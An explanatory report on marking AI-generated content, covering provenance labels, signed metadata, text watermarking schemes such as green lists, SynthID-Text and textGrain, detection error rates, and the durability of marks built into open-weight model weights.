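# Where to mark AI-generated content: in the model, the application or the distribution platform

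## The stages at which AI-generated content can be marked

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a machine-learning model has produced or altered. A provenance mark is any visible or hidden signal that identifies content as AI-generated, such as a caption reading "made with AI" or a faint pattern in a picture's pixels that only software can find. Interest in these marks grew as generated pictures became hard to tell from photographs. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) links this problem to risks for elections and public trust.

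Marks on text came later. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found in January 2026 that no major provider offered the public an easy way to check whether its model had written a passage. Google came closest, but its detector for text from its Gemini models had a waiting list. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a hidden text mark in August 2026, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in October. Both cited European law. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still called text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

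### From the weights to the reader

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, often billions of them. The developer controls the weights until it publishes them. After that, anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then called open-weight, and the developer cannot see what the copies produce.

A language model generates text through a decoding program, which runs the text so far through the model's weights to get a probability for every token (a word or part of a word). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Whoever runs the model controls this program. For a closed model such as Claude, that is usually the developer or a cloud partner, while anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model. The party running the model can know things about a text that nobody later in the chain can recover, including the prompt, the words the model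 could have used instead and how likely each one was. Many image generators instead turn random noise into a picture in steps, but the party running the model can plant a pattern there too, in the starting noise.

An application then packages the output. The application may be a chat window, a design tool or a word processor, and it often belongs to a different company, which reaches the model over a network connection called an API. The application's operator can see whether the model wrote a whole letter or only corrected its punctuation. The operator also knows the file format and the user's account, but may not know whether the model's output already carries a mark.

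Marks are sometimes lost between the model and the application. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators before the European marking duty took effect. Eight of the ten companies that used their own model in their own product added machine-readable marks to the images. Only 11 of the other 40 systems did, and most of those 40 were built on someone else's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which develop open image models, supply watermarking code with some of their models, but the researchers found no watermark in many of the products that used those models.

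The content then leaves the application, as a downloaded file or as copied text, and the user controls it. The user can crop an image, take a screenshot, convert a file, or translate and retype a paragraph without the company that ran the model knowing.

A distribution platform, such as a social network or a video site, receives the upload. The platform knows who posted the content and how many people see it, but it has to rely on the uploader's declaration, any marks that arrive with the file and its own guesses to tell where the content came from. It also decides whether its upload software keeps or discards the information attached to the file, and whether readers see a notice beside the post.

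Some companies operate at nearly every stage. Google trains and runs models, offers them in its own applications and owns YouTube. For most content, though, the company that knows a machine made it is different from the company that could tell the reader.

### Two meanings of "model level"

People use the phrase "model level" for two different kinds of mark. Anthropic says in its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that it applies its text watermark "at the model level", meaning that the mark is present whichever Claude product the text comes from. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness that settles which word comes next, which makes it a change to decoding. The help page's list of limitations supports this, since for six older Claude models the watermark may not be reliable if a customer changes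 certain sampling settings from their defaults, and those settings control how the decoding program picks among likely tokens.

The other kind of marking, structural marking, changes a model's weights so that its output carries a mark whoever runs it. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, lists four points at which a mark can enter a text model. Two involve changing the weights. A developer can train the mark in, for instance by having the model learn from the output of another, watermarked model, or can edit the weights after training by adding small random numbers to some of them. The other two leave the weights unchanged and instead have the decoding program adjust either the probabilities of the next token or how it picks from those probabilities. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and Souverain criticises an earlier classification for filing decoding marks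 under "text" and not "model". Research on marking through the weights is still active. *OpenStamp* (2026) puts the marking logic into a model's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token, so that decoding needs no change.

Marks added during decoding and marks built into the weights differ in who can turn them off. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who has the weights can read the model's probabilities directly and pick tokens without the marking step, so a decoding mark is optional for every user of an open-weight model. For a closed model, the company controls the mark and decides whether customers can turn it off. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide to the text of supported models. OpenAI leaves its own off for API customers unless they turn it on, according to *OpenAI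 text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). A mark in the weights can't be turned off this way, but none of those Gloaguen and colleagues tested survived all the ordinary changes people make to open models, such as compressing them or training them further.

### What a checker needs

Marking and detection methods are most usefully grouped by what someone must have to read them. The grouping below follows Puccetti's, with visible labels added.

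| Method | What it is | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A hidden signal carried by the content itself; in text, a statistical pattern in the choice of words | A detector and, for text, normally the key: the secret number that sets the pattern |
| Structural marking | A signal in the output that comes from changes to the model's weights | The key and, for several techniques, the model as well |
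| Signed metadata | A cryptographically signed record of origin that travels attached to a file | The file with its record intact, and software that recognises the signer |
| Label | A notice that people can see or hear | Eyes or ears |
| Logging | A provider's record of its outputs, for later comparison | Access to that record and a search for close matches |
| Classifier | A detector that guesses AI origin from style, with no mark to read | Only the content |

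Signed metadata is the easiest hidden mark for outsiders to check. The main standard is Content Credentials, developed by the industry coalition C2PA. Any compatible tool can read a credential and verify its signature. The signature covers the exact content, so a later alteration shows up as a mismatch.

The owner of a text watermark usually has to keep its key private, because anyone who holds the key could forge the pattern, so the owner decides who may check for it. Each check also covers only one provider. Anthropic's key can indicate that Claude was probably involved in a passage, but it can't show that a person wrote the passage or rule out another company's model.

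Logging leaves the text unmarked. The provider stores its model's outputs and later compares a given passage with them, flagging any stored passage whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Puccetti's main concern about logging is privacy, because keeping every output conflicts with users' right to have their data erased. For images, a provider can store a fingerprint, a compact code computed from the image, instead of the image itself.

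Classifiers, which companies such as GPTZero and Pangram sell, are the only option for identifying AI-generated text when no provider has marked or logged it. They detect habits of phrasing, or wording to which a language model assigns unusually high probability. Puccetti reports that they do well on curated test sets and worse in real use.

### Two kinds of error

A check returns a probability unless it relies on a label or an intact signature, and two rates describe how often its verdict is right. The true-positive rate is the share of marked texts that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it flags. For a classifier, the two groups are AI-written and human-written texts. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises both rates, so researchers usually fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and report the resulting true-positive rate.

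Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and a platform runs it on 10,000 posts, of which 100 carry a watermark. The detector flags 95 of those 100, but it also flags 99 of the 9,900 posts that have no watermark, so more than half of its 194 flags are wrong. If 5,000 of the posts had carried a watermark, the same detector would have produced 4,750 correct flags and 50 wrong ones.

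A false-positive rate that sounds strict can be far too loose where marked text is rare. Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false flag in a million human texts. A stricter threshold misses more marked text, starting with short passages because they contain fewer word choices to test.

### An image on a social network

An image made in ChatGPT gets two hidden marks, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). One is SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark in the pixels, and the other is a C2PA record signed by OpenAI. The image has no visible label unless the user asks for one in the prompt.

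If the user downloads the file and posts it unchanged, both the signed record and the watermark reach the platform. If the user posts a screenshot, the signed record is lost, because a screenshot is a new file that copies only what was on the screen. The watermark has a good chance of surviving because it is part of the displayed image, though OpenAI warns in its help pages that cropping, compression and editing can degrade it.

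Markers can also be lost at upload. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight large platforms, all eight stripped its C2PA-style marker, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open. A platform can read a marker before discarding it, but platforms vary widely in whether they then show a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools to five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. By March 2026, when Indicator repeated the test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. OpenAI had been attaching credentials to images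 since 2024, so the improvement suggests that much of the earlier failure lay in how platforms handled the signals.

A reader who sees the picture without a label can still upload it to OpenAI's public web tool, which looks for both the record and the watermark. If the tool finds either, that is good evidence that OpenAI's tools produced or exported the image. OpenAI says that finding neither does not rule this out, because the signals may have been lost.

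### A paragraph pasted into a post

For example, a user might generate a 400-token paragraph (about 300 words) on a topic in psychology with a writing application that uses an OpenAI model through the API. The application's developer has turned on the text watermark, so the decoding program leaves a statistical pattern in the words as it selects them.

The application shows the paragraph in a window, so there is not yet a file to attach a signed record to. If the application exported the text as a PDF or Word document, it could embed a record there, but copying the paragraph from the document would leave the record behind. C2PA has a way to hide a record in plain text using characters that take up no space on the screen, which could be pasted along with the text. Puccetti considers the approach immature and notes that a simple clean-up of the text removes the characters.

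The word pattern stays intact when text is pasted into a social network, because copying the words copies the pattern. Readers there see an ordinary paragraph, and probably nobody on the network can detect the pattern. OpenAI grants access to its detector case by case, to researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's detector is open to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational bodies, and to some business customers that must check their own Claude output. The network could run a classifier, but the result would be a guess. OpenAI could search its logs for the text if it had kept it.

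Suppose a fact-checker with access to the detector tests the post. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token psychology passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. If the user had pasted only half the paragraph, the figure would be about 80%, the rate for 200 tokens. OpenAI describes detection as "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less freedom to choose between words. Text watermarks depend on this freedom, which is called entropy. Anthropic says that its own watermark, even when detected, cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The writing application might have had that information, but the pasted text does not contain it.

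If the developer had left the watermark at its default setting, off, the post would contain no mark for anyone to find.

Anyone can still check the image even if it loses its signed record on the way, but a platform may be unable to read the paragraph's only mark even if it arrives intact. A duty to mark content at the source would therefore do little for the reader unless somebody at a later stage also had a duty, and the means, to act on the mark. This leaves open who should be obliged to add a mark, who to preserve it, and who to show it.

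## The case for marking text as the model generates it

Text pasted from an application is only a string of words. It has no room for a signed record, as an image file does, and no pixel values that software can change slightly without anyone noticing, as a photograph has by the million. Anthropic says plain text has no space for metadata tags or hidden characters, Free Press Journal reports. C2PA can add invisible characters to text, but they are easy to strip out, so a mark meant to survive copying has to be in the choice of words.

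The party running the model is best placed to mark text through word choice, because only its decoding program has the probabilities that show where several words would do equally well. An application that receives the finished text could ask a second model to reword it and add a pattern to the new wording, but then it pays to generate the text twice and alters sentences the user may already have approved.

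Marking at the source also covers products that other companies build on the model. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested image generators and found that machine-readable marks were rare among products that relied on another company's model. If a provider marks text inside its own decoding program, the chatbots, email assistants and essay tools built on its model all emit marked text without their developers having to do anything.

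### Favouring some words: the green list

The easiest scheme to follow comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model's probabilities start out as scores, one for each token in a vocabulary of often 50,000 or more. The watermark adds a few operations before the decoding program draws a token:

1. The program combines the secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to start a random-number generator. The same key and token always produce the same numbers.
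2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of the tokens, and a "red" list, which holds the rest.
3. The program adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the score of every green token and converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It draws a token in the usual way and moves to the next position, where a different token precedes the choice and the split is therefore different.

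Setting δ = 2 multiplies a green token's weight by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the chance of the green word rises from 50% to 88%. The effect is much smaller where the model is nearly certain. If the model gives "Obama" a 99% chance after "Barack", and "Obama" is red while all the alternatives are green, the chance of "Obama" falls only to about 93%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a stricter version that banned red tokens, but dropped it because it would often prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

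The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the tokens that fall on it. Someone who writes without the key lands on green by luck, in a share γ of cases. For a text of T tokens with G green ones, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)),

which is the surplus of green tokens divided by the amount that such a count normally varies by chance.

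If γ = 0.25, a 200-token text would have 50 green tokens by chance alone, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If 100 of its tokens are green, z is (100 − 50) / 6.1, or about 8.2, and an unmarked text would score that high less than once in a trillion times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which would take only 75 green tokens here. By their calculation, that threshold wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000.

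Longer marked text is easier to detect because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to length, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. If half the tokens are green, a 50-token text barely passes the threshold, with a z of about 4.1, and a 40-token text fails.

In the paper's own test, a small open model continued news articles for 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were passages that the model had memorised and was reproducing nearly word for word, so it had few word choices that could carry the mark. The detector caught every text in the three quarters where the model had the most freedom to choose its words.

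Repeated phrases cause a different error. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name thirty times collects thirty green tokens from one chance assignment. The detector can avoid this by counting each repeated phrase once. The program can also seed the random number generator with several preceding tokens, because longer sequences repeat less often. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) studies this variation.

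However, the scheme lowers the quality of the text because it changes how often words appear. Suppose the model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%. If the more likely word is green and the other is red, its chance rises to 98.5%. If the colours are reversed, its chance falls to 55%. These two cases are equally common, so its average chance across them is 77%, and the program uses the less suitable word more often than the model's probabilities warrant.

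### Changing the source of the randomness

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a way round this problem in 2022. A decoding program already uses random numbers to draw each token. Aaronson proposed computing them from a key and leaving the probabilities unchanged. Anthropic, whose text mark belongs to the same family, compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as random to the players as before, but someone who knows where in pi the game started can check the list of moves against the digits.

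*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a watermark from Meta that builds on the proposal, explains how it works. For every candidate token, the program computes a number R between 0 and 1 from the key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself. It then picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token.

For example, suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. Here the key produces R = 0.5 for "overcast" and R = 0.7 for "grey". Raising 0.5 to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.32, and raising 0.7 to the power 1/0.4 gives 0.41, so the model chooses "grey", which has the higher score. With different preceding words, the key might have produced R = 0.8 for "overcast", and the model would have chosen it with a score of 0.69. Over many contexts with these probabilities,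 the model chooses "overcast" 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

The marking can still be detected, because a token is more likely to be chosen when its R is high. The detector recomputes R for each token and adds up −ln(1−R), which grows steeply as R approaches 1. Unmarked text scores 1 per token on average. Where the model had an even choice between two words, the word chosen in marked text scores 1.5 on average. Over 200 such choices, a marked text would total about 300, against 200 for an unmarked one, whose total normally varies by about 14. Sander and colleagues also give the exact distribution of the score for unmarked text, so a provider can set a threshold for the false-positive rate it wants.

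Because the key now determines every draw, the same prompt with the same key always gives the same answer, so a user who presses "regenerate" gets an identical reply. The text can also fall into a loop, since a recurring phrase leads to the same next word, which can lead back to the phrase. Sander and colleagues restore some variety by switching at random between two keys. Google and OpenAI each found another solution.

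### A tournament and a budget

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, picks each token through a knockout tournament. In a three-round version, the program first draws eight candidates at random from the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate word a 0 or a 1 for every round. In each round, the candidates are paired and the one with the higher number for that round advances, with ties broken at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

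For any particular key, this makes words with a 1 more likely to be chosen. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" has a 1 in a given round, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey". That happens a quarter of the time, so the chance of "overcast" rises from 50% to 75%. Over all possible keys, however, neither draw in a pair has an advantage, and both came from the model's own probabilities, so the winner follows those probabilities too. The detector looks up the zeros and ones for the words in the text and averages them. The average is about a half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

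Ordinary randomness in the first step lets the same prompt produce different answers. SynthID-Text switches the watermark off whenever the same few preceding tokens recur within a response, which prevents loops and preserves the probabilities of whole responses as well as single words. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the method also has a second mode that gives up a little text quality for a stronger signal.

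OpenAI's textGrain lets the developer limit how much of the model's randomness the watermark uses. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) reports an example that Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's technical report, gave to China Science Daily. A model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys stays at 50%. Once the key is fixed, the program still draws at random, but one word is more likely than the other. An even choice has one bit of entropy, a measure of randomness, and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88, so the watermark has used about 0.12 bits, whereas Aaronson's scheme would use the whole bit.

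A smaller budget leaves more variety and less evidence. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes textGrain as combining the green list's randomness with the unbiasedness of Aaronson's method, and analyses how best to recover its weaker signal. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. Sander and colleagues report that Meta's method beats SynthID-Text at every level of variety they tried. Each company has ranked its own method first, so these comparisons are a weak basis for choosing a method.

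### Whether readers can tell

Many Claude users objected when Anthropic announced its watermark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) sorts their complaints into four claims: the watermark makes the text worse, it secretly identifies users, it is too easy to remove, and it is impossible to remove. The last two contradict each other. The first is the most damaging to the case for marking text during generation, because a watermark that made text worse would affect everyone, including people whose text no one will ever check.

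Google has the largest body of evidence on how watermarking affects quality. It served a watermarked version of its Gemini model to a portion of live users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between that version and the unmarked one, across about 20 million responses. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Both studies tested the watermarking mode that preserves the model's probabilities.

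The live test included so many responses that it would probably have exposed even a small drop in general satisfaction. But few people rate replies, and a thumbs-up doesn't show that a proof or a contract clause is correct. Benchmarks measure some of what ratings miss. 樊 reports that OpenAI's Astra model showed no practically meaningful decline on several of them with textGrain switched on. Sander and colleagues found that accuracy was preserved on 12 benchmarks, and found no perceptible difference in 6,000 comparisons by human raters in five languages. All these tests come from companies that want to deploy the method, but the mathematics also supports their results, because a scheme that keeps each word's probability doesn't systematically favor worse words.

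Anthropic says that its mark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. This is a design choice. Sander and colleagues cite research on watermarks that carry several bits of information, which a provider could in principle use to encode an account number. Users without the key have to trust the company on this.

### Where there is nothing to choose

All of these schemes mark text by influencing which token is chosen when several would fit, so they fail where only one does. Anthropic's example is a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, where "Principia" has to be followed by "Mathematica". In Aaronson's scheme, a token with a probability close to 1 is chosen whatever its R, and in a tournament, every candidate is that same token.

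A 200-token passage that is mostly fixed, with only 20 even choices between two words, would average about 210 on Aaronson's score, against 200 for an unmarked passage. Chance variation is about 14, so the detector would usually miss it. A passage ten times as long with the same proportion of choices would average 2,100 against 2,000, with chance variation of about 45. Even at that length, the detector would catch somewhat under half of such passages at a false-positive rate of 1%.

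Code is a common example of text that leaves little room for a mark, and mathematics is another. A program may break if one symbol changes, so most of its tokens have no alternative, and the mark has to go in comments and arbitrary choices such as names. This matters especially for OpenAI's rollout because one of its two marked products, Codex, is a coding tool.

The strength of a watermark's signal depends on how many words the model chose, which can be very different from how much it contributed to the ideas. If a person asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly every word in the result is still the person's own, and the watermark can appear only in the corrections. A translation by Claude carries the full mark even when a human wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of it.

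Better detectors can recover part of what is lost. Sander and colleagues run a small auxiliary model over the text to estimate how much choice there was at each token, then give more weight to the tokens with more choice. In the example above, if a detector scored only the 20 tokens that mattered, the expected score would be 30 for marked text and 20 for unmarked text, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The marked passage would then stand out by more than two standard deviations instead of less than one. The same researchers also search a document for high-scoring stretches, which lets them find a marked passage in a document ten times its length. Neither method can find a signal in a passage where the model had no choice of tokens.

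### Who marks text now

Three large providers had adopted text watermarks by the end of 2026, but they apply them to quite different shares of their output.

| Company | Method | Start | Text that carries the mark by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | 2024 | Text from the Gemini app and website |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | August 2026 | Text from all supported Claude models, worldwide |
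| OpenAI | textGrain | October 2026 | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU |

When Google introduced its text mark, Google DeepMind (2024) called it a building block and said it "isn't a silver bullet". In October 2024 it released the method as open source. In Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at Google DeepMind, argued that a sophisticated method is no use if it can't run at the scale at which people use AI models. Google describes using the mark in its consumer products, the Gemini app and website, but not in the applications that other companies build on Gemini.

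Anthropic has gone furthest with this approach. Its mark covers its own products, its API and the Claude models that customers reach through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and users cannot switch it off. Anthropic at first promised only that models launched on or after 2 August 2026 would carry the mark from the start, and that older ones would follow. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) records that Anthropic still listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as unmarked on 23 September, but listed both as marked by 8 November. By early December the list had grown to 19 models, going back to Claude Opus 3, and all 19 carried the text watermark on Anthropic's own services. The exception is six older models, whose mark may fail under non-default sampling settings, so a developer could weaken it by accident or on purpose.

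OpenAI chose a narrower default. ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU were to receive marked text on all plans in the weeks after 5 October, while API customers anywhere can turn the mark on for selected models. OpenAI is working with cloud companies to offer their customers the same option. According to Rijo, OpenAI has not named the selected models or explained what makes a ChatGPT reply eligible. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company hasn't said whether the mark will ever become a global default.

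So far, only Anthropic's deployment delivers the promised benefit of marking text in the model, which is that one mark covers every application built on it. OpenAI lets each application's developer decide whether to mark text.

Outsiders have had trouble confirming even that the marks are present. Desyatirikov tested Claude without the watermarking key, using a published method that asks a model to copy a string of digits and then choose one of four words. If a watermark is active, the digits should shift the choice in a consistent direction. The method detected no watermark in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. An experiment on an open model suggested a possible reason. The watermarking program may treat digits in the prompt as a sequence it has already seen, and so switch the mark off for the word choice that the test measures.

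A redesigned test found a shift on Fable and none on Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5, which were still unmarked. After Anthropic extended the mark to those two, one of them showed a shift of the same size. This change is good circumstantial evidence that the watermark exists, but it isn't proof. Fable refused 44% of the requests, unevenly enough to break the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, and an unmarked open model produced a shift just as large.

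### What the provider cannot see

Once a user copies a text, the provider can't know whether an editor checked every line, whether the user rewrote half of it, or whether anyone published it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that drafts a press release itself and uses Claude to clean it up, translate it or format it. The release could then carry an AI signature even though people decided everything in it. Critics conclude that the provider is the wrong party to mark text, because it knows the least about how people will use it.

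The provider doesn't know what will happen to the text after generation, but that is a stronger objection to labels than to watermarks. A watermark records only that a particular company's model probably chose many of the words. The provider knows this when the text is generated, and if it doesn't record it then, no one can reliably recover it from the text later. Editors and publishers know what happened afterwards and can add that information themselves. A newspaper can state that its staff reviewed a translated article, with or without a watermark, but it can't add a Claude watermark to a reader's letter that arrived without one. The limits of the provider's knowledge are therefore a good reason to let someone else decide what readers are told, but the watermark still has to come from the provider.

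A provider also can't see where its text will end up, so it can't mark only the paragraphs that Europeans will read. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. OpenAI instead bases its default on where the user is. If someone in New York writes an article with ChatGPT and a website in Paris publishes it, the article has no mark under the default settings, although its readers are in the EU. OpenAI accepts that gap in return for what it calls "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". The worldwide default is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a text came from a model, but it also marks a great deal of text that no European law concerns.

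Marking text as the model generates it can't stop people from rewording the text later, which weakens the pattern. The method also works only while the company controls the decoding program, and the company loses that control once it publishes the model's weights.

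## Whether a mark can be built into model weights

Someone who wants to remove a watermark from Claude's writing has to reword each text. Users of an open-weight model control the decoding program, so they can keep a decoding watermark out of everything the model writes, with no loss of quality, by choosing software that doesn't add one.

Six of the nine widely used chat models that Puccetti listed in late 2025 had published weights. To mark the text these models generate, their developers have to use structural marking and build the mark into the weights before release.

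That mark then has to survive whatever users do to the model. Many users quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits to fit the model on a smaller computer. Others fine-tune it by training it further on their own text. Some merge several versions by averaging their weights, for instance to combine one version's skill in German with another's in mathematics. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People usually make these changes for reasons unrelated to the mark, and they can erase it without knowing it was there.

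### Training a model to imitate marked text

Gu and colleagues published the most widely used approach in 2024. The developer takes a model whose decoding program applies a watermark, such as a green list, and trains a copy of the model to imitate the marked output. The copy can learn from finished marked texts or, for more precision, from the marked probabilities at each token. After training, it favours green words even when the decoding program doesn't apply the watermark. The usual green-list detector still works and needs only the text and the key.

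The copy learns the rule imperfectly, but the detector still tests for the original rule. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this mismatch with a method called OpenMark, which trains a small second network alongside the model to select which words to favour. The rule shifts during training towards one that the model can learn, and the detector tests for the resulting rule.

Fine-tuning is a harder problem, and an experiment by Xue and colleagues helps explain why. They trained a marked model further on ordinary text, on watermarked text, and on text with the watermark reversed so that red words dominated. The mark survived training on watermarked text but faded with the other two. Ordinary writers use red words freely, so training on their text makes the model stop avoiding them. OpenMark's training includes reversed text to make the model less sensitive to such changes,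 which slows the loss of the mark but doesn't stop it.

A developer can also train the model on more marked text to help the mark survive later fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-2, a small older model, imitate marked text for about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. They then fine-tuned it on general web text for 2,500 steps. The detector still caught 63% of its output at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 47% after the shorter training. That is a modest gain for more than 200 times as much training text, and nobody knows whether it would carry over to a large model.

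Scharff and colleagues concentrate on merging. At each training step, their method temporarily blends the marked model with the unmarked original, in random proportions, and adjusts the marked model until the blend also produces marked text. They tested this on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With one common way of merging, detection was on average 25 percentage points higher than after ordinary imitation training, and up to 51 points higher in some cases. The method barely reduced detection before merging, when the detector caught 98% of English texts.

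The researchers also fine-tuned marked models for German or mathematics. Detection in the new speciality fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25%, while detection outside it fell to between 28% and 40%. People fine-tune a model to use it for its speciality, so the mark is weakest in the text the model will mostly write.

### Adding secret numbers to the weights

Other methods skip the training and edit the weights directly. GaussMark, which Block and colleagues published in 2025, adds small random numbers to a chosen set of the model's weights, and the developer keeps those numbers as the key. To check a text, the developer calculates how the chosen weights would have to change to make that text more likely and compares the direction of this change with the secret numbers. For marked text, the two agree more closely than would be expected by chance. Each check requires the key, the model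 and a calculation much like a training step.

Estimates of how well GaussMark works vary widely. Gloaguen and colleagues detected 99% of 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B at a false-positive rate of 5%. *OpenStamp* reports 85% for the same model at a false-positive rate of 1%, and only about half when the noise is weak enough to match the text quality of OpenStamp's own method. Some of the difference comes from the stricter false-positive rate, and the rest probably comes from tuning, since the user has to choose which weights to change and by how much. Merging hurts GaussMark too. In Scharff and colleagues' test, detection fell from about 89% to 34% after an equal merge with the unmarked original.

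In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues use a simpler edit. They give each token in the vocabulary a secret number, drawn from a bell curve, and add it to that token's score in every context. Suppose a model would choose "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40%. If the secret numbers are −0.4 for "overcast" and +0.6 for "grey", the chance of "grey" rises to 64%. The detector, which doesn't need the model, adds up the secret numbers of the tokens in a text, counting each different token once. A high total indicates the mark. In tests on OPT-1.3B, an older open model, it detected the mark in at least 80% of responses of around 300 tokens, excluding very repetitive ones, once the secret numbers were large enough.

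A single green list always favours the same words, so someone who collects enough output could work out the pattern. OpenStamp avoids this by building several green lists into the model's final layer. The model's internal state determines which list applies, so the favoured words change with the meaning of the passage. To detect the mark, the developer checks whether the marked model assigns a text a higher probability than the original model does. This test detects nearly all unmodified output, but its false-positive rate is harder to determine than that of a single green list. The typical score of an unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so the developer has to set the threshold from samples.

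### What "unremovable" means

Christ and colleagues prove that their mark is unremovable, a term they define through a game. A developer marks a model and gives it to an attacker, who returns an altered version. The attacker wins if that version has no mark and its quality is still acceptable, so removing the mark by ruining the model doesn't count as a win. The mark is unremovable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

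The proof needs an assumption about what the attacker knows, because an attacker who could train an equally good model wouldn't need the marked one. Christ and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the marked numbers and can only guess at the originals, which could lie in any direction around them. If the vocabulary has n tokens and the secret numbers have a typical size of ε, marking moves the model a distance of about ε√n. An attacker who doesn't know the direction has to move it roughly εn/√(log n) to remove the mark. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ignoring constants, that is dozens of times as far, which is enough to ruin the text.

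The assumption is false for many current models. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models normally have no adjustable number of this kind for each token, which is equivalent to having each number set to zero. A developer would have to add the numbers to hold the mark, and an attacker who knows the standard design could set them back to zero. The proof for text also covers only attackers who change these numbers and leave the rest of the model alone. Christ and colleagues argue that other attacks would give no real advantage, but they leave the proof to future work.

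They also attacked their own mark by adding more random noise to the numbers. When they doubled the strength of the mark's noise in this attack, text quality fell to zero at the highest setting, while the detector still caught at least half of the responses. Random noise is a crude attack, though. Gloaguen and colleagues put the same kind of mark into Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned the whole model on web text. After 500 steps, detection at a 5% false-positive rate had dropped from 98% to 24%, and text quality, by their measure, had improved slightly. This is consistent with the theorem because fine-tuning changes the whole model and draws on fresh examples of good writing. But an ordinary user can do both, so the guarantee offers little protection in practice.

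### Marking a few experts

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. At each layer, a router sends each token to only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) use this structure to confine a mark to a small part of the model. They pick three experts in secret and train only those to favour a fixed green list covering a quarter of the vocabulary.

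To check a text, the developer runs it through the marked model to see which tokens the three secret experts handled. The detector counts the green words that follow those tokens and compares the count with what the unmarked model would have produced. In one of the models, OLMoE, the secret experts handle about 37% of tokens, so the detector can check around 110 positions in a 300-token text but only about 37 in a 100-token text. Across the tests, the method catches about half of 100-token texts.

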